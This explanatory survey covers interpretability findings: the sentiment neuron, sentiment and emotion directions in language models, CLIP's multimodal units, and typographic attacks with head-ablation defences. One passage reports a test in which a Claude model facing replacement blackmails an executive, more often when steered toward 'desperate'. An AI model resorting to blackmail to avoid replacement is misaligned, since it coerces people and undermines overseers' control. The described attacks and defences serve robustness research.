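Fel and colleagues also doubt that separate directions are the right units of description. Some concepts came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, and others clustered together more than the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. They propose instead that a token is a sum of blends, each between a few typical examples. One patch might be partly rabbit in a blend of animals and partly brown in a blend of colours. They call their evidence preliminary, but they prove that if the proposal is right, a single layer's activations generally fit more than one set of concepts. Their 32,000 concepts would then be one of several workable descriptions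 of the model.

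## A language model's sentiment unit

Le and colleagues found their face unit because they searched for it. Five years later, three researchers at OpenAI came across a striking unit without looking for one, this time in a network trained on text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict Amazon product reviews one character at a time. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether the review so far was favourable. (Radford was later the first author of the CLIP paper.)

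The unit was only partly unintended. The researchers wanted a representation that captured sentiment (a positive or negative attitude), so they chose reviews as training text. An earlier method trained on novels had done less well on sentiment, and they suspected that novels were the wrong kind of text. But the training objective did not include sentiment, and they did not expect to find it in a single number. In OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they wrote that they were "very surprised".

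### Predicting reviews one byte at a time

The training data were 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. In English text a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. The network was recurrent, which means that it reads one byte at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, its state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, but a recurrent network has to store in its state everything about the earlier text that it will need later. This one was a variant of the LSTM, a common recurrent design, which updates its state as

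$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot u_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the list of 4,096 values after byte $t$, $u_t$ is the proposed new content, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ each hold a number between 0 and 1 for every unit. A unit keeps its old value when its $f$ is near 1 and its $i$ is near 0.

One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors and brought the loss down to 1.12 bits per byte.

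Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network learned sentiment so cleanly. They guess that sentiment is important enough in a review to help predict the text. For example, suppose a review contains five evaluative remarks, all praise or all complaint, with either equally likely. If the network doesn't track the tone, predicting it adds 1 bit of loss at each remark, or 5 bits in total. If it does, the first remark adds 1 bit and the other four add almost none. The average review is about 460 bytes long and has a total loss of about 520 bits, so the 4-bit reduction is less than 1% of the loss, but the network needs to carry only one number forward to achieve it.

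They also suggest that the number is stored in one unit because each unit has its own gates, which probably makes it easier to hold a value steady in one unit than in a combination of many.

### How a sparsity penalty exposed the unit

To test the representation, the researchers trained a linear probe on the network's final state after each labelled text. With labels $y_n$ of +1 or −1, the classifier minimises

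$$\sum_n \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_n(w\cdot c_n+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term, called an L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it grows at the same rate however small a weight is. If giving a little weight to some unit of the network would lower the error by less than it raises the penalty, the weight stays at exactly zero. The more usual penalty, on squared weights, grows very slowly near zero, so it tends to leave thousands of small weights in place.

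The researchers used L1 regularization because it worked better when they had few labels. They then noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and when they checked each unit's contribution, one stood out. The distribution of its final values on IMDB film reviews had two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units got 92.88%. Because the gap was only 0.58 points, Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. A strong supervised method from 2014 had reached 91.87%, and the best result at the time was 94.09%.

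The full representation did even better on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews. It reached 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, which combined 30 models. According to OpenAI, the representation needed only 11 labelled examples to match an older network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best.

On Yelp business reviews, however, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number grew ten-thousandfold. With all the data it reached 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common words and short phrases. The researchers suggest that the network, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or location, and that its final state mostly reflects the last few sentences of a long text.

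### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

The network can also write reviews by choosing a next byte from its predictions, reading that byte, and repeating. The researchers did this while holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1. The network wrote praise for a hammock that keeps its shape and some well-fitting trousers with the unit at 1, and wrote that a blank package was "A waste of time and money" with it at −1. The control wasn't perfect, since two of the negative samples begin by calling the item great.

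This is a form of steering, and it is the only evidence in the 2017 paper that the unit affects what the network does. The paper includes about a dozen random samples, but it doesn't report how often the tone came out as intended or compare the results with fixing some other unit. The two sets of samples still differ clearly enough to show that the unit can set the tone of a review. As with any steering, this doesn't show how much the network depends on the unit when it runs normally.

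### What was left without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, challenged the claim that the unit holds nearly all of the sentiment information. Using the weights OpenAI had released, they trained classifiers on all the units, on every unit except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. Their figures differ slightly from those of 2017 because they split the data in another way. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

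| Units available to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by half a point on IMDB and raised it slightly on the Treebank. The other units therefore together carry nearly all the same information. The sparsity penalty would have obscured this, because when several units carry similar information, it tends to keep the strongest and set the weights on the rest to zero.

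The 0.58-point gap reported in 2017 also came from IMDB, where the unit does best. On the Treebank, the unit alone makes about 40% more errors than the full set of units.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 units picked at random. Most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. Only about one in 40 of these groups would include the sentiment unit, so that unit can't explain the result. In another test, they removed units in order of their weight in the classifier, highest first. Accuracy stayed above the sentiment unit's until only about 100 units were left.

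Despite these results, the unit is unusual, because it took about 100 other units to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the network and again found one strongly predictive unit, with the sign reversed, so the original unit was not a fluke of one training run.

In their last test, they added "Wonderful" to the end of every sentence in the Treebank test set, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. One word made little difference to IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten copies of "Wonderful" cut accuracy there to 50.30%.

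Averaging the state over the whole text mostly prevented this. Classifiers trained on the average still scored 89.13% on the Treebank with "Wonderful" added and 89.73% on IMDB with ten added words. So the network's state held information about the earlier text until the last word largely overwrote it.

This makes sense because the network is trained to predict the next byte, and the tone of the latest phrase is often more useful for that than the verdict of the whole review. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of local sentiment. Using the final state to classify the whole review is a shortcut that works because most reviews end in the tone they had throughout.

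### Present, concentrated and used

The disagreement is easier to follow if one separates three claims about information in a model.

Information is present if a probe can read it from the representation. Nobody disputes this for sentiment in the 2017 network.

Information about sentiment is concentrated if a few units hold it and the rest do not. Checking this takes two tests, one with only those units and one with all the others. The sentiment unit alone is enough to predict sentiment well, at least for long reviews, but most of the information is also available in the other units. Donnelly and Roegiest therefore refuted the claim that the sentiment unit holds nearly all the information.

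The model uses its sentiment unit if its own output depends on that unit. The 2019 results have little bearing on whether it does, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input. The network still had the unit while it read each text, so some of what the other units contained may have come from it at earlier steps. The results also don't undermine the finding that fixing the unit changes the reviews the model generates. Neither paper reports removing the unit while the network reads and measuring how much worse it then predicts reviews.

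### A sentiment direction in transformers

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, ran this kind of experiment on transformers, mostly models from the open Pythia family with up to 2.8 billion weights. They looked for a direction in the residual stream instead of a single unit.

They began with short made-up film reviews, each containing one of 30 positive or 30 negative adjectives, and recorded the model's activations at the adjective. A clustering method split these activations into two groups without using labels, and the line between the centres of the groups gave a sentiment direction. Four other methods, some of which used labels, gave similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.7 or more.

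The direction reflects context as well as individual positive and negative words. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the reading at "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and turns positive after a few layers. The reading changed sign in at least 96% of 27 similar examples.

To test whether Pythia uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took Treebank sentences that the model classified correctly and replaced the activation along the direction with its average, at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Doing the same along random directions changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. On IMDB reviews, removing the direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

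The apparent strength of the effect depends on how the direction was chosen. In another test, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment readings of a positive and a negative phrase in a single layer. The direction from clustering changed the model's answer in 14.8% of cases, while a direction found by searching for the largest effect on the model's output changed it in 53.5%. The removal results above also come from directions found by this kind of search. The researchers warn that the search can overfit and push activations outside their normal range.

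### Sentiment stored at commas

Unexpectedly, the model stored some of the sentiment at commas. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy on the Treebank sentences fell to 82%, a drop nearly half as large as the one from removing it everywhere. When they replaced everything stored at each comma with the average for commas, accuracy fell to 81%. So for this task, almost all the useful information at the commas lay along the sentiment direction.

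A second experiment used short stories in which, for example, Jack loves parties and somebody else hates them. The model had to predict how Jack feels about an invitation. The researchers swapped "loves" and "hates" in the values that attention heads read, but kept the attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift to other words. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 38% when they changed the values at the phrases themselves, by 37% when they changed only those at the commas and full stops, and by 75% when they changed all the values.

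The full stops had more effect relative to the phrases when the question was further away. Their effect was 0.29 times that of the phrases with no extra text between the phrases and the question, and 1.15 times with 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase. A plausible explanation is that, at a later token, the model can retrieve one summary from a full stop more easily than the same information from every word of the sentence.

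The 2017 unit behaved in a somewhat similar way. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence in which most of something "got lost in the film". The unit moved towards negative after "lost" and then further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues report the same pattern in several families of models, but it may not hold for every task. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on simple logic puzzles, then either set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero or kept only the activations at those tokens. The tokens were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of twelve layers in GPT-2 small, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and no layers in Google's Gemma.

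### Emotion directions in newer models

Work on newer models has moved from positive and negative sentiment to particular emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction for each one. The main axis along which these directions differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. They stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

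Finding such directions is weak evidence by itself. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging these vectors over a story ignores word order. The averages still distinguished 12 emotions in stories written without naming them, because a story about grief contains related words even if "grief" never appears. Given one story with the emotion and one without, the averages ranked the one with the emotion higher 84 to 88% of the time.

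Barenholtz's criticism applies to the claim that the model represents emotion and not only emotion vocabulary, but not to two of the other results. In one, two user messages differ only in the reported dose of a painkiller, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and the "terrified" reading in later layers is higher for the dangerous dose. In the other, Sofroniew and colleagues steered an earlier version of the model in a test where it plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and has a chance to blackmail an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when they added a small amount of the "desperate" direction, and none when they added the same amount of "calm".

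The colon just before Claude's reply is a parallel to the commas. Across eight test prompts, emotion readings at that colon predicted the readings during the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation ending the user's message.

Steering a model with a direction and removing that direction can lead to different conclusions about whether the model uses it. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a direction for pleasantness from about 450 short passages covering eight emotions and a neutral category. Removing it lowered accuracy on Treebank sentences by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and by 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, which brought Qwen down to chance level. Adding the direction steered the text generated by Llama and Mistral models, but not by Qwen and Gemma. Steering alone would therefore have suggested that Qwen does not use the direction.

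Radwan's controls, like those of Tigges and colleagues, were random directions, and removing one caused a drop of at most 0.88 points. That comparison may overstate the emotion direction's importance. A random direction usually carries very little of a model's activity, so removing it disturbs the model less.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much two small Qwen2.5 models rely on eight emotion directions to classify sentiment. A probe using only these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Removing all eight lowered the models' own accuracy by more than 9 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by less than 1 point. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activations 6 to 23 times as much, measured by squared size.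 When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down to match, it lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random directions did. On Treebank sentences the difference was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The models may use the directions more than these small figures suggest, because Khan and colleagues could remove only part of the emotion component while matching the random removals. Going by their average figures, they removed about 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. For the same amount of disturbance, removing emotion from tweets did three to four times as much damage as removing something random. But the eight directions overlap heavily with a general direction for positive and negative text, so the damage may have little to do with emotion in particular.

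Redundancy is another reason that removing a unit may understate how much a model uses it. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion directions in large language models are spread over many units and layers, with the same information available in several places. The 2019 classifiers still worked without the sentiment unit because of this kind of redundancy.

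## CLIP and the words written in pictures

Alec Radford, who led the work on the sentiment unit, went on to develop CLIP at OpenAI. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit him with first noticing that CLIP was learning to read. CLIP was trained only to match pictures with captions, but pictures on the internet often contain words, and their captions often repeat them. The group's article, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes units that respond to a thing, to drawings of it and to its written name, and shows that adding a word to a picture can make CLIP misidentify what it shows.

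### How CLIP learns to match

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because people describe similar pictures in very different words. A transformer trained this way learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Training the network to match pictures with captions, instead of predicting the words, made learning another four times faster.

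They collected pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 search terms, mostly words that are common in the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ as the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

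The first term covers the choice of caption, and the second covers the choice of picture. Training also adjusts the temperature $\tau$, but Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100. The only random change they made to the pictures was cropping. SimCLR also blurs pictures and shifts their colours, which would make small writing harder to read.

A trained CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further training. The user writes a caption for each category, and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. The first fraction in the loss, computed over these captions, gives a probability for each category. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images, about the same as a standard network trained on all of them.

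### Why reading lowers the loss

A model that guesses among 32,768 captions has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Suppose the picture is a book cover, its caption includes the title, and one caption in a hundred is about a book. A model that recognises only that the picture shows a book has about 328 captions left, and its loss is about 5.8. A model that reads the title can bring the loss close to zero, because probably no other caption contains the title.

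This situation is common in web data. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs (OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection). They found text in 54.6% of the pictures. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% after allowing for small recognition errors.

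LAION-2B probably overstates how common this is on the web. Its makers dropped pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a low similarity score, so the collection favours pictures that CLIP matches easily to their captions, including those with text. In Conceptual 12M, whose makers did not use CLIP, Lin and colleagues found that 37% of pictures contained text and 6% of caption words appeared in the picture, or 17% with the same allowance.

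Painting over the writing in LAION pictures lowered CLIP's average similarity score between picture and caption from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas chosen to match the position of text in other pictures lowered it only to 0.326, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the words.

They also trained small CLIP models from scratch on sets of three million pairs. In one set, every picture contained text but no caption repeated any of it. A vision transformer trained on this set reached 13.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 13.1% for a random selection of pairs. In another set, every caption word also appeared in the picture, and accuracy fell to 1.3%. Text in the pictures therefore did little harm unless the captions repeated it. As in the earlier SimCLR example, learning an easy feature, here the written words, suppressed the learning of a harder one, the objects. Shorter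 captions in the second set may account for some of the drop.

### Units for spiders, money and Donald Trump

Goh and colleagues mainly studied units in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network. For each unit, they synthesised images that strongly activated it, collected the dataset images that activated it most, and rendered English words as images to see which ones it responded to. They judged 76% of 50 sampled units interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

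The best-known unit responds to photographs of spiders, to the word "spider", and to Spider-Man, both in costume and in comic drawings. OpenAI compares it to a cell in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. An older image network that Goh and colleagues used for comparison had a unit for faces that responded little to drawings or text.

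Goh and colleagues suggest that this kind of abstraction comes from matching pictures with language. Text models learn which subjects go together, and the image encoder has to represent the same subjects for its output to match. A picture of the word "spider" and a picture of a spider both tend to have captions about spiders, so treating them alike helps the encoder match each picture to its caption.

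"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines one unit, for Donald Trump, at every level of activation, not just the highest. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand and found that more than 90% of those that activated the unit by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less. A few pictures about black and gay rights produced strongly negative activations, so the researchers collected 20 more from an image search, and those also produced negative activations. The unit therefore responds to a range of associations, and most strongly to Trump himself.

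Another unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI activated it by adding that string to a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The team changed the picture rather than setting the unit directly, so other units may also have contributed to the wrong answer.

OpenAI also reports a unit for the Middle East that is associated with terrorism, one for immigration that responds to Latin America, and one that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These units don't show how often CLIP's answers are biased. Goh and colleagues point out that a unit for hateful content could even be useful, for example by helping CLIP match hateful pictures with captions that refute them. But OpenAI expects the associations to persist when people adapt CLIP to other tasks, sometimes with effects that are hard to notice.

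### A city without a unit

Members of the OpenAI team ran their own photographs through CLIP and found that it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes even a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a San Francisco unit but didn't find one, and they couldn't neatly break the recognition down into units for ideas like "California" and "city" either. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many units or in some more complicated form.

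The evidence that CLIP recognises San Francisco is informal, but OpenAI also cites tests in which CLIP identified the city where photographs were taken. CLIP therefore contains information about San Francisco, but the team could not find a unit in which it is concentrated. Even a long catalogue of units will miss knowledge of this kind.

Which subjects get a unit also seems partly random. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. CLIP represents most people it recognises through combinations of related units instead of individual units.

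### The apple labelled "iPod"

When Radford learned that CLIP was using text to classify pictures, he suggested trying to fool it with misleading words. Goh and colleagues credit Chelsea Voss with confirming that these typographic attacks worked, including on real objects. In the best-known example, reported by Gizmodo, the team taped a piece of paper labelled "iPod" to an apple. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, with higher confidence than it had for the unlabelled apple.

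Goh and colleagues tested CLIP on a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. The model assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod", 0.5% to "weasel" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

These percentages overstate CLIP's certainty. In zero-shot classification they must add up to 100% across the captions offered, which did not include "a meerkat with the word iPod written on it". The temperature also exaggerates small differences. If $1/\tau$ is at its limit of 100, a gap of only about 0.06 in cosine similarity produces a ratio of 95.5 to 0.2. CLIP may well represent both the animal and the word, and the list of captions forces a choice between them, though a person given the same list would choose "meerkat".

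Anyone can carry out the attack with a pen and paper, without knowing the model's weights. OpenAI attributes it to units that respond to both an object and the word for it, since writing the word is an easy way to activate such a unit. This explains why the word can stand in for the object, but not how a word in one corner of the picture affects the model's summary of the whole picture.

### Heads that carry text to the image summary

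Later researchers mostly studied CLIP models built on vision transformers, where it is easier to trace how information about the writing reaches the model's summary of the image. The writing occupies some of the patch tokens, and only attention heads can move information from those tokens to the class token, which holds the summary.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for these heads in five models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They wrote a wrong category name on each picture and trained two probes on the class token at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low at first, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and passed 99% at the last layer.

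They then gave each head a score for how much of its attention goes to text. With $\alpha_{j}(x)$ as the attention that the class token pays to patch $j$ of picture $x$, the score is essentially

$$T=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha_j(x)}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j(x)}$$

where $D$ is a set of 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom centre. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. Because the words were always in the same place, a head that simply attends to the bottom of the picture would also score well.

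Hufe and colleagues therefore added a second step to the selection. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off one head at a time and kept each change only if it improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. To switch off a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patch tokens alone. They selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 24 to 29 in each of the others, which have 288 to 576 heads.

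The top-scoring head in the smallest model generally attended more to the patches when a picture had added words. Ordinary photographs fell into two groups, and the group in which the head attended more to the patches contained incidental text, such as watermarks or copyright notices. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the head may attend to the class token by default when it finds no text. The attacks became less effective when they forced the selected heads to attend more to the class token, and more effective when they forced the heads to attend more to the patches.

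Switching off the heads raised accuracy on pictures with printed category names by 17 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Hufe and colleagues had used such pictures to choose the heads, so their results on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes are better evidence that the method works. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 such photographs, the gain was 12 to 17 points. On Disentangling, a set of 180, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. The method also worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin cancer. Adding misleading words had reduced its accuracy on one test set from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

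Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly fell by less than one point. The largest drop was 1.7 points, in recognising types of aircraft. In reading tests, where the models had to choose which of several words a picture showed, accuracy fell by roughly 8 to 30 points.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which used text-recognition software to find words in each picture and blur them. On ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words added, all five models were 2 to 11 points more accurate with blurring than with heads switched off. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas switching off heads is a single change to the model. Blurring may be the better choice for someone who only wants protection, but the work on heads is more valuable as an explanation of the weakness.

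### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify's score uses only attention weights, so a head can score highly for attending to text even if it transmits something else. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes two scores based on the content of each head's output. Neither score requires pictures labelled with the objects they show.

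Liu and colleagues first trained a sparse transcoder on each attention layer in the last fifth of the network. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a later step instead of copying its own input. They gave every head a separate encoder, so each learned feature belongs to a single head.

The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. If the feature activates on $n$ pictures and $e_i$ is CLIP's representation of picture $i$, then

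$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A feature has high clarity when the pictures that activate it look much alike, as they do for a feature for Siamese cats. A feature for writing may have low clarity because it activates on book covers, shop signs and watermarked landscapes, which have little else in common. Liu and colleagues score each head by averaging the clarity of its features, then select the heads that score more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

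For the text attribution score, they shrink each picture slightly and write a word in the empty strip along one side. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to token $j$, and $g_j$ how strongly the value at that token points in the feature's direction. The head's output along the feature is then $b=\sum_j a_j g_j$. If the head attended a little more to token $j$, this output would change at the rate

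$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b)$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax. They set negative values to zero and average the rest over the text patches to get $m_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches to get $m_{\text{other}}$. The score is

$$\text{text attribution}=\frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}}+m_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a text patch and 0.1 to a patch of fur. The feature is for fur, so $g$ is 0 at the text and 1 at the fur. Then $b$ is 0.1, the rate is −0.09 for the text and +0.09 for the fur, and the text attribution is 0. Dyslexify's score for the same head would be 0.9.

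After selecting the heads, Liu and colleagues redirected all of the class token's attention in those heads to the class token itself. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. PAINT is a set of 110 photographs with sticky notes. For the pictures in the last column, an image generator added words as neon signs, billboards and so on. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, uses labelled pictures to learn an extra token for the text encoder. "Gated" means a head is switched off only when its output is larger than is usual for a picture without text.

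| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

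Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 46.9 points, with a loss of up to 1% on clean pictures. The largest gain came from one model on the Disentangling set, which has fewer than 200 pictures, and its 95% confidence interval is 39.4 to 54.4. The clarity score rose by 13 to 23 points on the much larger set with generated text. The 1% loss is an average for the clarity score. The largest model lost 3.3 points, and gating reduced that loss to 0.4.

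Switching off the same number of late heads at random was much worse on average. But in the largest model, the best of 20 random draws gained 12.6 points on the generated text, compared with 12.8 for the heads selected by the clarity score. Removing other heads can therefore help too, although random removal usually did far more damage on clean pictures.

The clarity score almost stopped predicting which heads mattered when Liu and colleagues added words from a set of only five to the pictures used for scoring. CLIP rates pictures with the same word as similar, so features for writing received high clarity scores. The problem disappeared when the researchers measured similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

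In another test, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in the smallest model, and a similar ranking in a larger model. The text attribution score therefore identifies heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms real words.

The transcoders may not be necessary. In July 2026, the same group published a method that needs less computation, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the learned features with random directions in each head's output and applies nearly the same text attribution score. The scan took less than a minute per model. Accuracy averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, compared with 70.8% for text attribution with transcoders, and 77.0% on the generated text, compared with 76.7%. The November paper also reports that a method without any dictionary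 ranks heads as well as its text attribution score. The transcoders do add the clarity score, which needs no pictures with added words, and features that a person can inspect.

### Whether reading is a fault

Many tasks depend on reading, because a slogan, a street sign or the name on a medicine bottle may be the most important thing in a picture. Lin and colleagues found a trade-off when they trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, only on pictures containing text. Its accuracy on questions about written words rose from 15.4% to 19.1%, but its success rate at finding the photograph that matches a description fell from 48.9% to 42.9%.

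They also trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs after removing every picture in which their software detected text. It responded much less to written words but reached only 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model. OpenAI used nearly four times as many pairs, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from removing text.

Reading the words in a picture is a shortcut only in some settings. In the training data, those words are often a good guide to the caption, so using them is reasonable. Relying on them fails when somebody puts a misleading note on an apple, or when a model uses lettering on an X-ray or a logo on a truck. The weakness is that CLIP's summary gives the user no simple way to ask about the object and ignore the label. Switching off heads is a crude way to do this, and Hufe and colleagues recommend it only where misleading text is more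 dangerous than losing the ability to read. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on reading for future work, so the small drop in performance they report on clean pictures covers only object recognition.

### Models that combine an image encoder with a language model

Vision-language models pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. In principle this helps with typographic attacks, because the user can ask either what the object is or what the label says. But in most of these models the language model receives all the patch tokens instead of only the class token that summarizes the image, so protecting the class token does not stop the written text from reaching the language model.

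Both 2026 papers therefore removed the selected heads' output entirely. They tested models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading words. The July paper, by Liu and colleagues, reports average gains of 1.0 to 1.7 points for the Qwen and Gemma models and almost no gain for InternVL. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, rose from 70.1% to 71.7%.

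A control in the November paper weakens even these results. Removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers helped about as much on the easy and medium questions. Removing the selected heads helped more only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. For InternVL, two training runs of the transcoders selected largely different heads in the deepest layers, and removing them had no effect. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that no small group of heads in InternVL is responsible for the problem.

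Misleading words probably still cause some errors in the Qwen and Gemma models, because removing heads improved their answers on attacked pictures by more than chance would explain. The weakness may be larger than these small gains suggest, since text can also reach the language model through other heads. All of these are open models from 2025, and neither paper tested the strongest closed models of 2026.

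## Image models that are right for the wrong reasons: X-rays, fish and factory parts

CLIP can remain sensitive to writing in images after developers adapt it to a new subject. Kauffmann and colleagues found this sensitivity in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. PubMedCLIP gave chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients similar representations, as a diagnostic test requires, but the similarity came largely from annotations printed on the images.

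They call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, he could tell from his trainer when to stop.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 and covers X-rays, photographs of trucks and fish, and pictures of factory products. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, announced it in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. The announcement calls models such as CLIP a "single point of failure", because a flaw in one can affect everything developers build on it.

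### How BiLRP divides a similarity

A similarity score depends on two images, so a heatmap of one image can't fully explain it. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing the score among pairs of places, one in each image. Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to both images.

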